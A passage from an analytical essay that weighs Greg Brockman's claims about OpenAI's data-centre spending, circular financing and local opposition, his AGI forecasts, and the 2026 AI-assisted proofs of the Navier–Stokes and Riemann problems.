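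Cleanview also compares the $19.2 billion per gigawatt cited by Crusoe's chief executive, which includes the gas plants, with the $9 to $11 billion that a typical data centre building costs without chips. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a grid customer pays for power stations through its electricity bills instead of up front. Still, the extra spending was supposed to speed things up, and so far it hasn't done so by much.

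Secured capacity can move or be delayed long after a company has announced it. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent site. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline meant for the Stargate campus there.

### Circular money and reckless spending

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, objected in October 2025 to deals in which AI companies finance one another. When Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's own money funds some of its sales. Luria called such transactions the "unhealthy part" of the AI ecosystem. He thought they could artificially prop up valuations, and that investors might abandon Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave if they decided the ties were too close.

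Brockman has acknowledged that the build-out needs creative financing, and says the spending will pay for itself. Suppliers in many industries lend to their buyers, so this is a reasonable answer if enough money eventually comes from customers outside the circle. If it doesn't, the guarantees make things worse, because Nvidia would have to pay out just as it lost one of its largest customers. Duprey reports that Nvidia expects AI labs backed by its balance sheet to provide "roughly a quarter" of its business next year, so Luria's concern has become more serious since he raised it.

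Markets have started to react roughly as he predicted. On 4 December 2026, after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares were down 8% and CoreWeave's 12%. Nvidia's fall also followed a difficult Senate hearing for Huang, so OpenAI's revenue was not the only cause.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described OpenAI's spending as "YOLOing", from the slang "you only live once". When Key Context asked Brockman about the charge of recklessness, he replied that OpenAI estimates future demand from current demand and from what it expects its models to be able to do in six, 12 and 18 months. That method is sensible for chips that arrive within 18 months, but much less useful for deciding on a 20-year lease.

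A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at this year's projected cash burn of $45 billion. But it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. Amodei, as a competitor, has an obvious interest in the criticism, though Anthropic now has higher revenue and much smaller losses than OpenAI, according to 박.

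### Local opposition

Brockman told Goldman that many of the numbers circulating about how data centres affect communities were "definitely not accurate". He accepted that OpenAI has to prove a data centre is good for the people who live near it, and said the company would do so over time.

Brockman has a good case on water. The Abilene site recirculates its cooling water, and OpenAI expects the finished cooling system to use about as much water in a year as four average households. OpenAI has also begun donating to schools near its sites. But neither measure helps with electricity prices, which Goldman reports the surge in demand is already driving up, and on-site gas plants also face objections.

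People near the sites don't seem persuaded. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, banned future data centres, and the Michigan project has met local resistance. Bans like Lordstown's leave OpenAI with fewer places to build, however much it is willing to pay. Goldman wrote in 2025 that data centres were becoming a source of election-season conflict in nearby communities. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* that in early November 2026 OpenAI was looking for a more appealing name for them. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that the company made new data centre commitments the same week.

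### Does the shortage vindicate the spending?

Compute was scarce in 2026. The interviewer at Brockman's April talk quoted Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying the availability of GPUs that year "rounds to zero". AMD said demand exceeded supply, and the memory maker Micron couldn't predict when supply would catch up.

This supports the orders OpenAI placed in 2024 and 2025. If the company had waited for proof of demand, it would have joined the queue later and had less to sell, so Abilene looks like a good decision despite its delays.

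But a shortage only means that buyers want more than suppliers can provide at current prices. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so investors are in effect paying part of its customers' bills. Customers might buy much less if prices had to cover the full cost of training, research and new data centres. Many of the companies queuing for chips also depend on investors' money, so their demand is a poor guide to what final users will pay.

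Altman sounded more cautious than Brockman in November 2026. He said many chipmakers were assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic would buy most of their output, but the labs had "some limited amount of demand". He still expected demand to grow in the long run, but worried about whether supply would match it over shorter periods, which is a serious worry for a company with leases to pay. The 2026 shortage is decent evidence that the gigawatt or so now running at Abilene is needed, but very weak evidence that the 8 gigawatts in Ohio will be, since most of that won't be ready until after 2028.

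## When does he expect AGI, and what does he say it will bring?

In April 2026 Brockman expected AGI "within the next couple of years", and by September he thought the world was "into the AGI era now". He was using different tests for AGI, so the two remarks don't quite conflict.

Brockman's oldest known forecast comes from John Collison's memory. At the end of the Cheeky Pint interview, Collison recalled asking him in 2017 how far away AGI was and hearing "two or three years". Brockman replied, "Did I say that?", and added that he didn't see a recording.

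| Date | What he said | Test he was using | Outcome by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AGI in "two or three years" (unconfirmed) | Not stated | Wrong: nobody had built AGI by 2020 | Cheeky Pint |
| About mid-2025 | "Somewhere in level three" | OpenAI's five levels | A description, with no date to check | Cheeky Pint |
| About mid-2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in two to five years | A solution to any open one | Happened in September 2026, sooner than he said | Cheeky Pint |
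| October 2025 | AGI is a "continuous process" | A milestone with no clear line | Impossible to score | Goldman |
| April 2026 | "70-80% there", AGI "within the next couple of years" | His own: AI can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer | Open until about April 2028 | Kantrowitz |
| September 2026 | "Into the AGI era now" | Most people's idea of AGI | No agreed measure | Stratechery |

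### The five levels and "jagged" ability

OpenAI's five levels rank AI by the kind of work it can do. From lowest to highest, chatbots hold a conversation, reasoners work through problems, agents take actions, innovators make discoveries, and organizations do the work of a whole company. In 2025 Brockman told Collison that level four, the innovator, was "going to be different".

AI hasn't moved through these levels one at a time. The OpenAI system that solved a famous mathematical problem in September 2026 did an innovator's work, but it also used thousands of agents that divided the work among themselves, which sounds a bit like level five. Yet in April Brockman had told Kantrowitz that the models still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do.

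Brockman calls this unevenness "jagged". A jagged system is far better than humans at some computer tasks and far worse at others. He expects AGI to be jagged too, but good enough even at its weakest tasks that it can do almost any intellectual task on a computer.

### Can anyone score these forecasts?

Brockman's April test for AGI was easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter in that it left out physical work and didn't require AI to outperform anyone, but harder in that it covered almost every task on a computer. An AI that beat people at 60% of economically valuable work would pass the charter's test, which requires only most of that work, but could still fail Brockman's if it couldn't do some ordinary office tasks.

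The figure of 70–80% is no easier to check, because he didn't say what it was a percentage of. If he meant tasks, the remaining 20–30% could easily take longer than those already done. He told Kantrowitz that the question was more of a "vibe" than a science.

By September he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A survey could test that, but people's thresholds change. Brockman said in April that if he had seen the current systems five years earlier, he would have said they were what OpenAI was aiming for. If other people raise their standards as he did, AI may keep approaching their threshold without crossing it.

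Brockman does not always pick the definition of AGI that suits him. When Kantrowitz told him that Jensen Huang thought AGI had already arrived, Brockman could have agreed but didn't. However, he may have had more freedom to use the word by September. Stratechery's interviewer remarked that the definition of AGI had been a fraught subject for OpenAI, and that he thought it was no longer in the company's agreement with Microsoft.

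Brockman distrusts dated targets. During the Dota project he set dates by which the bot would beat particular players, and the first date passed without a win. He concluded that a team can schedule its experiments but not their results. That is a sensible way to manage research, but it doesn't help anyone judge a forecast. His April 2026 forecast is the most testable of those he has made about AGI, but testing it would still require someone to list the tasks in advance.

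### The Millennium Prize forecast

He was much clearer about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and six were still open in 2025. When Collison asked whether AI would solve one, Brockman said there was "no question" that it would, and that two to five years was the right estimate.

Brockman gave the interview between spring 2025, when OpenAI launched Codex, the coding agent he discusses in it, and 5 November, when Goldman quoted it. Collison mentioned that the chat interface had arrived two and a half years earlier, which suggests a date around mid-2025. Brockman's window therefore ran from roughly mid-2027 to mid-2030.

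On 5 September 2026, OpenAI's system found a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

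The official problem has four versions, and proving any of them settles it. OpenAI proved the two that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also counts the problem as resolved. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

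OpenAI's researchers still guided the work by choosing the problems, giving different groups of agents different versions to try, and using Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. They started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

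A second Millennium problem was solved on 20 November, when Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had worked with internal versions of Anthropic's Claude, according to Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

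Brockman was right that AI would solve one of these problems, but it did so sooner than he predicted. The Navier–Stokes solution came 10 to 17 months after the interview. He was still closer than many others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to last until 2035. The forecasters faced a harder question, though, because Brockman only needed AI to solve whichever of the six problems was easiest for it.

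### How much of a data centre did it take?

Brockman had asked Collison to imagine the whole Abilene data centre working on one problem. The Navier–Stokes effort was large, but probably far smaller than that.

About 10,000 agents worked at once, and OpenAI says they produced around 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The solution arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. They averaged about 410,000 tokens a second over that time, or 41 for each agent, which is roughly the speed of a busy chat window.

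Abilene had roughly 300,000 GPUs running that September. If all of them had worked on the problem, each would have produced only about 1.4 tokens a second, and GPUs serving large models normally produce far more. The estimate is rough because agents also read text and run code, and OpenAI hasn't said how many GPUs it used.

The cost supports the same conclusion. Axios reported that OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. For comparison, the capital cost of the Abilene site, spread over five years, comes to about $63 million for 88 hours.

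These figures leave out the cost of training the model, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed and which may have been much larger. There is also no figure for the Riemann hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) stresses that Anthropic's computers must have mattered a lot, but notes that Alpöge hasn't said how much of their computing power he used.

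The result gives Brockman's argument about compute some support. Settling a related question about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000 agent-hours, which very few organisations could have paid for. But OpenAI launched the effort because its new model was so much better at mathematics than earlier ones, and there's no sign that an older model would have succeeded with that many agent-hours.

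### How his timeline compares

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

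If that pace held until April 2028, when Brockman's "couple of years" runs out, the horizon would reach about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. This makes his forecast look reasonable. But METR's measure mainly tracks models' strongest skills, and Brockman's definition depends on their weakest. A model with a four-month horizon would finish only half of the four-month software projects it tried, and it could still fail at some routine office work.

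The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and Brockman could both be right, because full automation is a far harder test than being able to do almost any task on a computer. That difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between 2028 and 2040.

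### Takeoff

In April 2026 Brockman said AI was in an "early phase of takeoff". He meant partly that AI was helping to build better AI, which sped up development. He also meant that chipmakers, software companies and customers were putting more and more effort into the technology, turning it from something peripheral into the main driver of economic growth.

There is decent evidence for the faster development. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. When Kantrowitz asked about OpenAI's automated AI researcher, which Kantrowitz said was due that autumn, Brockman described a system that could do everything an OpenAI research scientist does. He compared it to a junior researcher, who tends to pursue useless ideas if left alone for too long. That suggests people would still set the direction, so this is some way from AI improving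 itself unaided.

His figures for how fast work is changing are looser. He told Kantrowitz that in December 2025 models went from being able to do about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. In his April 2026 talk, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, he described the same jump, but in the share of "your code" that the tools were writing. These are very different claims, since programmers also plan, review and test. He went on to say the same shift was coming to all computer work in 2026. That looks unlikely in actual use, since by his own count in June only 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents.

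### What he thinks abundance looks like

Brockman expects access to AI to matter as much as access to a computer does now. In the compute-powered economy he describes, everyone has a "personal AGI", an assistant that knows its user's history and goals. He imagines people waking up to a report on what their agents did overnight. The agents might be running someone's business and ask the owner to call an upset customer who wants to talk to a human. He thinks this will let far more people start companies.

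He also expects discoveries like move 37 in every field. The program AlphaGo played that move in a 2016 match of the board game Go. No human expert would have played it, and it changed how people understood the game. He told Kantrowitz that the same would happen in mathematics, physics, biology and drug discovery, and perhaps even in poetry.

The Navier–Stokes result is a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo's move 37, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI. As Brockman explained, AI companies have got very good at training models on tasks with measurable results. A proof is either valid or not, but a cancer treatment takes years to test on patients. He accepts that curing a disease might require laboratories as well as computing, so the result is only weak evidence that AI will soon make similar breakthroughs in medicine.

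His medical evidence so far is mostly about how many people use ChatGPT. He told Stratechery that 300 million people a week ask it about health, and that OpenAI hopes to help find patients for clinical trials. He also has a friend with cancer who found a treatment through ChatGPT after doctors said they could do nothing. The number of users is impressive, but neither that number nor one friend's story shows whether people are healthier on average.

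### Who gets the compute?

Brockman promises abundance but predicts that compute will stay scarce. He told Kantrowitz that the pain of dividing up OpenAI's compute goes "up, not down, over time". Both could be true if ordinary answers become almost free while the largest jobs remain rationed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called the Navier–Stokes work a "very expensive process" but added that costs tend to fall, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. But by the time such a run is cheap, people will probably want bigger ones.

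In 2025 Brockman raised the idea of one GPU for every person, which would divide compute equally. With the 50 million GPUs he later considered realistic, about 160 people would have to share each one, and someone would have to decide who uses it first.

At the moment, AI companies decide how their compute is used. OpenAI started on the Millennium problems within about a day of hearing a rumour, then moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes when it looked most promising. If a typical health answer is 1,000 tokens long, the 130 billion tokens it used could have provided 130 million health answers, though on a different model. Nobody outside the company had a say in the decision, though it may well have been a good use of the compute.

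Brockman seems uneasy about this kind of concentration. He told Kantrowitz that AI's development can't be "done in secret by just one sort of centralized group", and he prefers an open system with many developers, safety standards and inspectors, like the one that grew up around electricity. That would spread power more widely than a single lab would, but it wouldn't determine whether a cancer researcher or a hedge fund gets the next 10,000 agents. If they go to the highest bidder, the hedge fund will usually get them. The public also couldn't buy access to the internal systems behind both Millennium proofs.

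### Measured effects so far

Brockman told Collison about a board member who doubted in 2018 that AGI was near. The board member argued that if it were, AI would already be producing massive economic value. Brockman thought the criticism was fair at the time, but said in 2025 that things were starting to change.

By late 2026 the economic change was still small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. These gains come from spending on AI and rising share prices, whereas Brockman's promise is about what people can do with AI. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

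GDP leaves out some of the benefits. Someone who gets good medical advice from the free version of ChatGPT adds almost nothing to GDP. Brockman also attributes the delay to people using models for much less than they can already do. He thinks the economy would change massively even if AI made no further progress.

This is plausible while so few people use agents. But it also means the economic figures can't yet support his claim about an AGI era, because slow adoption and overrated models would both produce small gains. If most office workers come to rely on agents and productivity still barely rises, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation.
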